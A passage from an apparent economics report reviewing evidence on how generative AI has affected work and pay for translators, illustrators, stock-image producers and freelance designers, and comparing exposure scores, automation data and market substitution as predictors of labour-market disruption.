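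The US industry has faced a similar squeeze, despite rising nominal revenue. By Frey's numbers, revenue rose 10 percent, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, while consumer prices rose by about 18 percent. The industry therefore shrank in real terms, even though employment grew strongly for part of that time. The *Financial Times* found that translators' share of US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak, but that figure covers only employees. More than half of the Quebec respondents were independent, and freelancers can lose most of their orders without anyone recording a layoff.

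Working conditions can worsen even when jobs and rates don't change. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, a US interpreting company, who still have their jobs but report heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

Beginners may be the largest omission. The translators in the Huxiu article say that clients choose only people with years of experience, but the cheap, simple jobs that used to provide that experience now pay too little or go to machines.

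## Evidence from illustration and stock images

Translators had more than a decade between the first popular app and the collapse in online orders, but illustrators had only a few months. OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and Midjourney followed in July. On October 3 the US company Anlatan added an image generator to its subscription service, NovelAI, which cost as little as $10 a month. The generator drew anime characters unusually well. Three days later hackers stole the model and published it, so anyone could run it for free.

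Illustrators got little warning from benchmarks. In 2022, researchers usually tested image generators by comparing their pictures statistically with a collection of photographs, or by asking people which of two models had followed a description more closely. Neither test compared a model's picture with a commissioned one. Eloundou and colleagues published their exposure scores only in 2023, and the scores mainly measured exposure to language models.

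### Uploads and attention on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the largest site for sharing anime and manga art. Viewing is free, and creators earn money from subscriptions, paid requests and book sales. AI pictures became common on Pixiv only after NovelAI launched its image generator, although DALL-E and Midjourney were already available. About 360,000 Pixiv posts carry a NovelAI tag, compared with fewer than 12,000 each for DALL-E and Midjourney. As in translation, the change came with a product that suited a particular group of users rather than with the first capable model.

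In November 2022, AI pictures made up about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. Kim and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of the launch, comparing every post from April 2021 to March 2023 by 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had all posted before it. The two groups' uploads moved in parallel before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent less than if they had followed the comic artists' trend.

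Only about 0.5 percent of existing illustrators went on to post mostly AI pictures, though the data don't show who used AI for sketches or ideas. Newcomers posted about 90 percent of the AI pictures, averaging 15 a month each, while existing illustrators averaged 1.6.

Kim and colleagues found evidence that the newcomers hurt existing artists in two ways. The first is by drawing attention away from them. New bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like, fell by 28 to 32 percent per illustration compared with comics. This matters for income because creators have to attract viewers before they can sell them subscriptions.

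Direct competition from AI illustrations differed between franchises such as *Pokémon* and the video game *Genshin Impact*. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. They estimate that a ratio of one half, compared with zero, was associated with a further fall of about 45 percent in bookmarks and 7 percent in uploads. The result for bookmarks is strong, but the one for uploads is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The illustrators most exposed to AI responded by drawing characters from more franchises and using fewer of the tags that AI pictures often carried.

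The 1 percent of illustrators who had posted most often cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the less active half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues also report that uploads fell more among commercial illustrators, who regularly link to sites where they sell their work, than among other illustrators (14.3 percent against 9.4 percent). But the 14.3 percent fall is measured against commercial comic artists, who increased their uploads by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists. Measured against those other comic artists, commercial illustrators cut their uploads by only about 4 percent, so the study gives little reason to think that people who drew for money cut back more than hobbyists.

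Uploads are also an indirect measure of disruption, since the study doesn't include anyone's income. An artist may post less because they have lost paying subscribers, or because they no longer want their work next to AI pictures.

#### Do comic artists still have protection?

Comics need the same character to look the same in every panel, which the image generators of 2022 could not manage. When Kim and colleagues gave NovelAI the same prompt twice, the character's guitar and shirt came out differently. This inconsistency protected comic artists from AI competition. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025, it advertised the model's ability to keep a character consistent across pictures. The technical barrier is therefore much lower, at least for short strips and picture books.

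It is less clear whether comic artists have lost work as a result. A comic also needs a story, dialogue and page layouts, and its readers may follow a particular author. The Pixiv data end in March 2023, and the study could not measure comic artists' losses before then because it used them as the comparison group. If AI also hurt comic artists a little, the 10.1 percent figure understates the harm to illustrators.

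### More orders for custom drawings in China

The same NovelAI model seems to have had the opposite effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where clients commission drawings. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) treated the leak of the model as a natural experiment, because image generators had been hard to use in China before it. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-body drawings of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model was unlikely to affect.

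They report that prices fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures are changes in logarithms, though, which approximate percentage changes only when they are small. An increase of 1.21 in the logarithm of orders multiplies the number of orders by e^1.21, or 3.35, which is a rise of 235 percent. The table converts the other estimates in the same way.

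| *Tachie* compared with wallpapers | As reported, all orders | Converted, all orders | Converted, completed orders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −47% | −39% |
| Number of orders | +121% | +235% | +223% |
| Revenue | +56% | +76% | +97% |

Most of the growth came from personal orders, such as pictures of characters the buyers had invented. Commercial orders changed much less. Artists who had joined before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it, so newcomers with AI tools took very little of the work.

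Zhang and colleagues conclude that artists should welcome AI, but higher revenue does not mean that artists were better off. Based on completed orders, artists did about 3.2 times as many drawings for twice the money. Their hourly pay fell by 39 percent if each drawing took as long as before, but rose by about 22 percent if AI let them work twice as fast. The study did not record how long the drawings took or whether the artists used AI. Part of the fall in the average price came from many new, cheap personal orders, so existing clients may not have paid less.

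The evidence is weak because it compares only one affected category with one other. Anything else that happened to character drawings or wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of AI. Still, the result is plausible. A person who wants a drawing of their own character may use AI to show the artist what they have in mind, and they usually need someone to make changes afterwards. On Pixiv, a viewer browsing for pictures of a well-known character can look at an AI picture instead.

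### Human and AI images on a stock-image site

Stock-image sites sell pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, so they provide more direct evidence of what buyers choose. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest sites, using about 3.2 million images by 62,000 producers. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept labeled AI images, but it continued to ban AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam grouped the images into 1,841 markets by search term and compared markets such as "tennis ball" with markets for brands such as Starbucks.

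The site charges the same price for every image, so competition from AI affects only the number of images sold. The latest estimates are in the abstract of a talk by Goldberg, the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| After the site accepted AI images | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active producers | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

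Suppose a market sold 100 images a month, all made by people. With these changes it would sell 182, of which 72 would be human-made and 110 AI-generated. If AI caused the whole change, 28 of the AI sales replaced human ones, and the other 82 were new demand or sales drawn from elsewhere. Market substitution in the sense used here is therefore 28 percent of the original human-made sales, although about three quarters of the AI images did not replace a human-made one on the site.

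Sales of human-made images fell by nearly the same share as the number of people producing them, so the producers who stayed sold about as many images each as before. Most of the loss therefore fell on those who left. Some of them may have switched to selling AI images, but the study doesn't cover what happened to the others.

Some human producers left before they faced any competition from AI images. According to Goldberg and Lam, the site put its policy into effect six months after announcing it. In that time, the number of active human producers fell by about 16 percent and their new images by about 14 percent, compared with the markets for brands. A measure based on purchases could not have detected this loss because no AI images were on sale yet. It would have predicted the later fall in sales only if the developer or the site had tested buyers' choices in advance.

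Buyers gained from a larger selection, and many more of them found something to buy. The conclusions about variety have changed. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg saying that AI images are "not just copies of one another or of existing images", but according to the 2026 abstract, they cluster around similar content, which may limit their value to buyers. The abstract also estimates that quality rose by 10 percent overall and 2 percent for human-made images, probably because weaker producers left. Quality here is a model's prediction of whether an image will sell, based on earlier sales, so it does not measure artistic merit.

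Waikar's article also repeats the 2025 paper's estimates that AI raised the number of images by 78 percent and sales by 39 percent. Like the Mihuashi figures, these were not converted properly. The correct figures are 119 and 48 percent, which are closer to the latest estimates.

Goldberg and Lam estimate that human sales fell by about 23 percent in the smaller markets and 38 percent in the larger ones. They nonetheless warn that small niche markets are particularly at risk, because AI production grew fastest there. Niches evidently gave human producers some protection, and according to the 2026 abstract, producers moved toward them.

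Legal rules gave human producers only partial protection. The site requires signed permission from anyone recognizable in a picture, which makes it harder to sell AI images of people. In markets made up mainly of pictures of recognizable people, human producers cut their output by about 17 percent, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. Their sales still fell by nearly a third, much as in other markets. Courts hearing artists' copyright cases face the related question of whether AI images replace the works that developers trained on.

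### Freelance designers

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that after image generators arrived, postings for image-related jobs on a large freelance platform fell by 17 percent compared with jobs that need more manual work. The Decoder reports that the study covers 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023, and that the image-related jobs were in graphic design and 3D modeling. It also notes that the games industry was in trouble at the time, which could explain part of the fall.

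Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found an effect that looks much smaller. They followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, those who offered design, image editing or art started 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to freelancers in less affected work.

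The difference is probably smaller than it looks. The average freelancer in the Upwork data started a job only once every two or three months, so most of the monthly figures were zero. The published percentages come from a transformation similar to a logarithm, which understates the percentage change when so many figures are zero.

For writers after ChatGPT, the study's headline figure is 2 percent fewer jobs. But it also reports that the chance of starting any job in a month fell by about 10 percent of its usual level, and that those who found work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs, which together imply a fall of about 14 percent. Hui and colleagues say the estimates for image work largely match those for writers. If that includes this breakdown, their result for image work is close to the 17 percent fall in postings.

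The sample also includes only people who still had a profile in April 2023. If an illustrator left the platform in January, all of their lost income is missing from the data, but any clients who moved to another freelancer appear as that person's gain. For example, if the number of jobs fell by 17 percent and the number of freelancers by 10 percent, each remaining freelancer would have only about 8 percent fewer jobs on average.

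#### Why success did not protect top earners

Hui and colleagues found that freelance designers with more past jobs, higher earnings or better ratings lost at least as much as others, and some estimates suggest that they lost more. Past automation, by contrast, mostly replaced routine work.

INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, goes further and describes top performers as the hardest hit, saying that for every 1 percent increase in past earnings, monthly income fell by a further 1.7 percent. That figure is for writing, and the paper gives 3.3 percent for image work. Read literally, this would mean that an image freelancer who had earned 30 percent more than a colleague would lose an extra 99 percent of their income. The calculation probably used the logarithm of past earnings, in which case the extra 3.3 percent applies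 to someone who had earned about 2.7 times as much. Many of the income estimates are also not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger that past success did not protect freelancers than that it made their losses worse.

Hui and colleagues suggest three reasons why AI hurt top freelancers more than less skilled ones. Top freelancers may do different kinds of jobs that AI replaces more easily. Less skilled freelancers may gain more from using AI themselves, offsetting some of their lost orders. Top freelancers also charge more and did not cut their prices much after AI arrived, so clients had the most to save by replacing them. The researchers could not test these explanations because they had no data on job postings, hourly pay or who used AI.

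The price explanation most directly concerns market substitution. In the earlier logit example, 30 percent of buyers preferred an AI logo at equal prices, and many more switched when the designer's logo cost $200. A more expensive designer loses these buyers unless the difference in quality is large enough to matter to them. If price is the main reason, a benchmark that compares AI with an average professional would not measure the threat to the best professionals.

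### Artists' income

Wage data cover far more of the workforce than freelance platforms do, and they show much less harm. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) tested whether pay, employment and hours changed differently in artistic occupations with higher exposure scores. The study, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, used employers' payroll data, a household survey that includes the self-employed, and a survey of AI use at work.

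In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis reports no clear fall in earnings in the occupations more exposed to AI. Some estimates suggest weaker employment growth, but they are uncertain. Hours changed more clearly than pay, which may mean that artists were trying more versions of their work without earning more for it. Artists who used AI mostly used it for ideas, drafts and basic tasks, not for finished work.

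These results do not rule out large losses for illustrators. The exposure scores are for language models, while illustrators mainly compete with image generators. If the scores rank illustrators below writers, illustrators fall in the less exposed group, and their losses could hide the harm to the more exposed group. The comparison also cannot detect a loss that all artists share.

Artists report more damage in surveys, though the results depend heavily on who answers. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. Fifty-four percent said AI had reduced their income, and 90 percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. A third said clients or employers now expected faster work. Some respondents had to base their work on AI images that clients sent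 them.

Almost all the respondents disliked AI, and most heard about the survey through artists' networks or social media. The results may therefore be biased in both directions, like those of the Quebec translators' survey. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong negative views may be overrepresented.

Other surveys differ widely. According to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse*, a report by five UK creators' groups campaigning for stronger creators' rights found that a third of illustrators had lost commissions to AI. *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026), a short news summary, reports that about 12 percent of creative workers in Japan, including manga artists, had lost income to it. Part of the gap comes from the questions asked, since an artist can lose a commission and still earn as much over the year.

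PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58 percent of 600 UK photographers surveyed had lost work to AI, yet respondents' income rose by 10 percent over the year. They may have replaced the lost work or charged more for the rest. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports slowing income growth and more mental health problems among 1,500 illustrators worldwide. Both trends could have several causes.

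Even a modest loss can matter because many artists earn little. Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues surveyed 1,451 visual artists in the UK and found that those whose main occupation was art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 a year, roughly half of full-time pay at the minimum wage. Artists with that income have little to live on while they look for new clients or train for another job.

Adobe, which sells image generators, gives a less worrying account. Its *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) finds that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, and calls the change redistribution rather than replacement. Six months is too short to separate a trend from ordinary ups and downs. The figures also cover job postings, while much of the reported harm is to freelance work.

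### Where the results conflict

| Market | What researchers counted | Change for human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | Uploads by existing illustrators | −10% |
| Mihuashi | Completed orders for character drawings | +223%, at lower prices |
| Stock-image site | Sales of human-made images | −28% |
| Upwork | Earnings of image freelancers | −5% as published, probably a larger fall |
| Large freelance platform | Postings for image-related jobs | −17% |
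| US artistic occupations | Pay in more exposed occupations | No clear change |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what buyers wanted. A blogger looking for a picture of a tennis ball can use any good one, while a Mihuashi client wants a particular character drawn to their instructions. AI replaced human work more in the first market and may have brought new customers to the second. A single substitution figure for "illustration" would average these opposite effects and describe neither market well.

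The results for jobs and pay also differ because clients can easily drop a freelancer, whereas Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that employees do a mixture of tasks and have contracts that change slowly. Freelance platforms therefore show the effect of AI early, but applying their percentages to every designer would overstate total losses.

Platform data would also overstate losses if freelancers replaced their online orders with work found elsewhere. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few do, because online and offline hiring are not close substitutes. If so, freelancers do not replace most of the work they lose on a platform.

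Platform data may also understate total substitution. A café owner who makes a poster with AI instead of hiring a local designer leaves no record on any platform. Stock-image sites also have no record of customers who make their own pictures instead, though Goldberg and Lam think few do, because customers pay largely for images they can use without legal trouble. Job postings do not show whether the remaining jobs pay less, and data on existing freelancers leave out beginners who never got a first order.

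Timing probably matters even more, because the data from Pixiv, Mihuashi and the two freelance studies all end in 2023. They therefore measure competition from image generators that often made errors such as drawing hands with six fingers.

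## Which measures have predicted disruption

Evidence from translation alone could not show which measure best predicts disruption. Comparing many occupations is more informative because the measures rank some of them very differently.

To compare measures fairly, researchers must fix each forecast before the outcome, because anyone can build a score that fits past losses. They must judge every measure by the same outcome, since a score that predicts slower hiring may not predict unemployment. They also need enough data to detect an effect of a plausible size. None of the studies below meets all three conditions for market substitution, because none has purchase data for more than a few kinds of work. The closest available data show whether people use AI to do a task or to get help with it.

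### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built a score from what people do with Claude, the AI model that their employer, Anthropic, sells. They took the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for a language model and kept those that people were already doing with Claude at work in significant numbers. An occupation's observed exposure is

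E = Σ tᵢ·wᵢ

where tᵢ is the share of working time that task i takes up. The weight wᵢ is 1 where Claude does the task by itself, ½ where it helps a person, and 0 where there is too little use to count. Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of the week on data entry that the firm's software now sends to Claude, 20 percent on letters written with Claude's help, and the rest on the phone. The clerk's observed exposure is 40 + 10 = 50 percent.

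Massenkoff and McCrory's scores, which reflect observed use of Claude, are much lower than the older scores, which reflect what a language model could do in theory. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Eloundou and colleagues had rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory saw nobody using Claude for it. They suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can all hold back use. Programmers had the highest score, 75 percent, and 30 percent of all workers scored zero.

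The same obstacles hold back buyers, so observed exposure is closer to market substitution than the older score is. But like other usage logs, it doesn't record lost orders. The half weight for assistance is also a guess, since help from AI can raise or reduce demand for a worker.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the score with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of coverage, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. At that rate, projected growth over the decade is about 4.5 points lower for programming than for an occupation with no coverage. Eloundou and colleagues' score alone had no such relationship with the projections. The measure of use therefore matched the projections more closely than the measure of feasibility did, but the projections are themselves forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the bureau's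 past projections added little to a simple extension of earlier trends. The bureau's analysts also knew that AI could write code, so the score and the projections may agree partly because both draw on the same news.

#### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among workers with no exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

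They estimate that the comparison could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would detect a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent. But the most exposed quarter has roughly 40 million workers, so one point is about 400,000 people. If all 53,000 US interpreters and translators lost their jobs at once, the comparison would probably miss it.

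There was a stronger hint of disruption in the hiring data. About 2 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate has been stable. Their monthly rate of starting jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. There was no such fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. The survey records no previous occupation for those who had never worked, so they can't be placed in either group in the unemployment comparison.

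By July 2026, newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment, though hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened, according to McCrory, now Anthropic's head of economics (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). McCrory does not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Both forecasts have dates, so later unemployment figures can be used to judge which was closer.

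### Automation and the jobs of young workers

Payroll records cover enough people to study small groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll processor, on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by 4 percent since November 2022, compared with 6 percent across the sample.

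Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed.

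Exposure scores, which estimate feasibility, identified the occupations where beginners' employment would fall, but they did not indicate that experienced workers there would keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main ranking uses ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, before most of the gap opened. Brynjolfsson's team also tried five other scores, some of them older than ChatGPT, and with each one young workers' employment fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

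Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from assistance using Anthropic's published data on Claude conversations, which classify each use as one or the other. They included both types and total use in one regression. The table shows the percentage difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 associated with a score one standard deviation higher, based on the March 2025 data.

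| Age | Automation | Assistance | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Among the youngest workers, more automation was associated with about 10 percent lower employment, while more use of AI in general showed no clear association. Claude data from later releases, up to April 2026, gave a similar figure of 8.4 percent. This is the best evidence that automation predicts disruption across occupations. Occupations that use AI equally often can have different prospects, depending on whether the AI finishes the task.

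This result is not yet a successful forecast, because much of the decline came before the measurement. The employment changes start in 2022, but the conversations date from early 2025 or later. A forecast would rank occupations by the March 2025 data and test the ranking only on what happened afterwards. Causation may also run in both directions, because a firm that cannot afford juniors has a reason to automate their tasks. And since the regression leaves out Eloundou and colleagues' score, it is not evidence that automation predicts losses better than feasibility does.

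#### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Critics have proposed other causes for the decline, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom, higher interest rates and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the boom matters. The most exposed occupations gained 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost 30, so the fall exceeds the earlier gain by about 17 points. Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and accounting for remote work reduces it from 17.9 to 15.2 points. However, Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much more of the decline.

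Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate halved to 9.1 points. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it fell to 8.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic could have hurt graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may replace the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's real effect.

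The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP records and 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The rest is a reason not to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

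The answer depends on which outcome is measured. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The result is compatible with fewer openings in exposed occupations, because a graduate who takes a café job instead of an office job still counts as employed.

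The conflict over pay is harder to explain. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, also used Claude data, but it reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in high-exposure occupations and no effect on employment, nearly the reverse of the payroll result. A researcher who can choose between jobs and pay after seeing the data can usually find one that fits the prediction, so a fair test needs a single outcome fixed in advance.

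### When exposure scores disagree

The most thorough test of older scores compared them with unemployment data. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) collected counts of people receiving unemployment benefits from every US state, by month and previous occupation, for 2010 to 2020. They then measured how much of the variation in unemployment risk each score explained. The best single score explained 10.7 percent. Frey and Osborne's well-known estimate of each job's probability of computerization explained 0.1 percent.

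The scores explained much more of the variation when combined. Lund and colleagues report that a combination of five explained 29.8 percent in the version that Frank and colleagues published in 2025. Adding the scores to a model that already included education, skills, state and season raised the share explained by about 18 percentage points. The scores often differ, so each seems to measure something that the others don't.

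This result gives little help with a release decision. One of the five scores, from Eloundou and colleagues, came out three years after the unemployment data end, so the model explains past unemployment but did not forecast it. In the 2023 version, Frank and colleagues tested the model on data they had held back, which guards against chance patterns, but those data came from the same decade. Researchers can also estimate the weights for combining the scores only from past job losses. Weights that fit the 2010s may not fit language models, and researchers could not estimate new ones until the losses had occurred. The percentage explained also does not show that more exposed workers were more likely to lose their jobs, because the model can give a score a negative weight.

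Dominski and Lee (2025) tried to keep their exposure score up to date by rating occupations against successive stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents. According to Lund and colleagues' summary, the study compared the months around the start of 2023 with the same period two years later. A score 10 points higher was associated with 5.6 to 8.5 points less employment and about 20 minutes' less work a week. This capability measure did track disruption, contrary to what the predictive claim would suggest, but the effect is implausibly large. An occupation 30 points more exposed than another would have lost 17 to 26 points of employment relative to it in two years, and the payroll records contain no general decline near that size.

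*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports that Gimbel and colleagues (2026) compared seven leading exposure measures and found the least agreement about the most exposed occupations, which are the ones a regulator would care most about. Yet the payroll study found similar losses among young workers with every score it tried, probably because all the scores separate desk jobs from physical ones, and beginners in desk jobs have had a bad few years. That would also explain why the gap shrinks among occupations with similar shares of graduates. A score that predicts these losses can still be useless for deciding between two office products.

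### Adding legal and business barriers

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga include obstacles to adoption in their measure. They argue that measures disagree because each combines separate questions into one number, so they rate each work activity from 0 to 4 on three scales: how much reasoning it needs, how much physical capability it needs, and how far laws or professional standards restrict AI. They estimate that 40.2 percent of US working time, weighted by its economic value, goes to activities within reach of current AI with no physical or regulatory barrier. A further 19.6 percent faces a regulatory barrier, mostly professional standards and legislation.

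Separating the barriers helps with forecasting because they change at different speeds. AI's reasoning may improve within months, while a licensing law can stand for decades. The third scale would distinguish the imagined contract reviewer from the podcast tool, which a test of accuracy failed to do. But Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, like Eloundou and colleagues, ask whether AI could halve a worker's time on a task, so their score covers assistance as well as replacement. They checked it against records of occupational licenses and workplace deaths. This check can confirm that the labels make sense, but not that they predict lost work.

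In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four language models score 2,087 work activities for AI's ability to do them and for the harm a mistake would cause. They capped the automation index at 0.3 out of 1 where a mistake could lead to serious litigation, and set it to zero where a mistake could injure or kill someone. Thirty-one experts checked a sample of 100 activities. They largely agreed with the models about capability (rank correlation of 0.88) but much less about risk (0.53 for managers and legal specialists). Where the models disagreed most with one another, the managers and legal specialists rated the risk higher than the models did.

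The people who answer for a mistake also decide whether to buy, so a score from a language model may overstate how willing firms are to replace staff in risky work. However, Gao and Huang assumed the caps and did not test the index against employment or sales. Data scientists score among the most replaceable, at about 0.70, but this is not evidence that firms have started to replace them.

*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) scores substitution directly. It rates tasks in freelance writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software development for automation, substitution and enhancement (how far AI helps the worker). Latif uses "disruption" for any large change in how people work and "vulnerability" for the threat to their livelihood, which is closer to what this report means by disruption. All four trades scored high on change and lower on vulnerability, partly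 because AI also speeds up freelancers' unpaid work.

Latif then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They described changes in how they worked and stronger competition, and those who had adapted their skills had different worries about losing work from those who had not. The survey was small and had no records of orders or income, so it cannot establish whether including substitution made the score more accurate. The design is still useful because it compares a score with the experiences of the people it describes. Repeating it with a few thousand freelancers and including their earnings a year later would come much closer to a fair test.

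### Jobs that could have gone but stayed

Economists have overestimated job losses before by relying on what was feasible. In the 2000s, a prominent study rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but according to Anthropic's report, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth a decade later. The study estimated which jobs could move abroad, much as exposure scores estimate which tasks AI could speed up. Neither estimate includes what an employer loses by making the change, such as having colleagues in the same building or suppliers under the same law.

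In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The next year, Stanford researchers reported that their model CheXNet beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 US radiology training programs offered a record number of places.

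Hospitals had good reasons to keep radiologists. CheXNet's test covered one kind of finding, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there, advise other doctors and sign the report. A measure of market substitution would have been accurate here, since hospitals that bought such software still paid radiologists to read the scans. The two measures therefore gave different results for radiology, which they had not done for translation.

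Two failed feasibility forecasts do not prove that such forecasts usually fail, especially since people remember these two because they failed. Feasibility scores were right about translators. The radiology benchmark was also very narrow, so its failure may reflect the limits of that test more than those of benchmarks in general. Demand for radiologists up to 2025 reflects a period when buyers had only narrow tools, and general models can now handle many more kinds of image.

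### Can anyone measure substitution before a release?

The main objection to using market substitution is that it would mostly record harm that had already happened. A developer can run a benchmark before launch but can't measure substitution until the product is on sale. Effects take even longer to appear in labor statistics. In the household survey, hiring of young people into exposed jobs visibly diverged only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

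Benchmarks have not given reliable early warnings of disruption either. Postings for image-related freelance jobs had already fallen by 2023, yet in October 2025 the best agent still failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index, which includes design work.

Some evidence about buyers is available before a full release. A blind choice experiment with 400 participants can estimate the share who choose the AI version to within about 5 percentage points. A pilot with a few hundred paying customers can also account for the effort of writing prompts and checking results, which the experiment leaves out. Sales of the previous version or a competitor's product provide a starting point for both the experiment and the pilot.

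Firms that adopt AI early can also provide evidence on hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company, whose staff use AI agents far more than most. By August 2026, the agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees produced more code and processed more contracts per person, and junior roles made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Managers increasingly looked for judgment and independence over technical knowledge.

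Anthropic is an unusual employer, and the number of junior hires can rise even as their share falls if total hiring grows. But the smaller share fits the payroll data, in which slower hiring hurt young workers. A developer could track the same figures at several ordinary firms that had agreed to use a model early. This would measure a form of disruption directly, while an experiment with buyers measures only the first step toward it.

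These early measurements have limits. A three-month pilot could overestimate or underestimate substitution, because it includes the customers keenest to switch but misses those who take a year to change their habits. It is also too small to lower market prices, so it cannot show how many new customers a cheaper service would attract. Workers may also react before any sales occur, as some stock-image producers did.

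Results also go out of date as models improve. ChatGPT affected creative adaptation, which Google's 2016 translation system had not. A developer would have to repeat the test for each substantially better model, which takes more work than running a benchmark. Benchmarks could help the developer decide when to repeat it. For example, a jump in a model's score on illustration briefs is a good reason to ask illustrators' clients again.

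## Economic models of how fast to deploy

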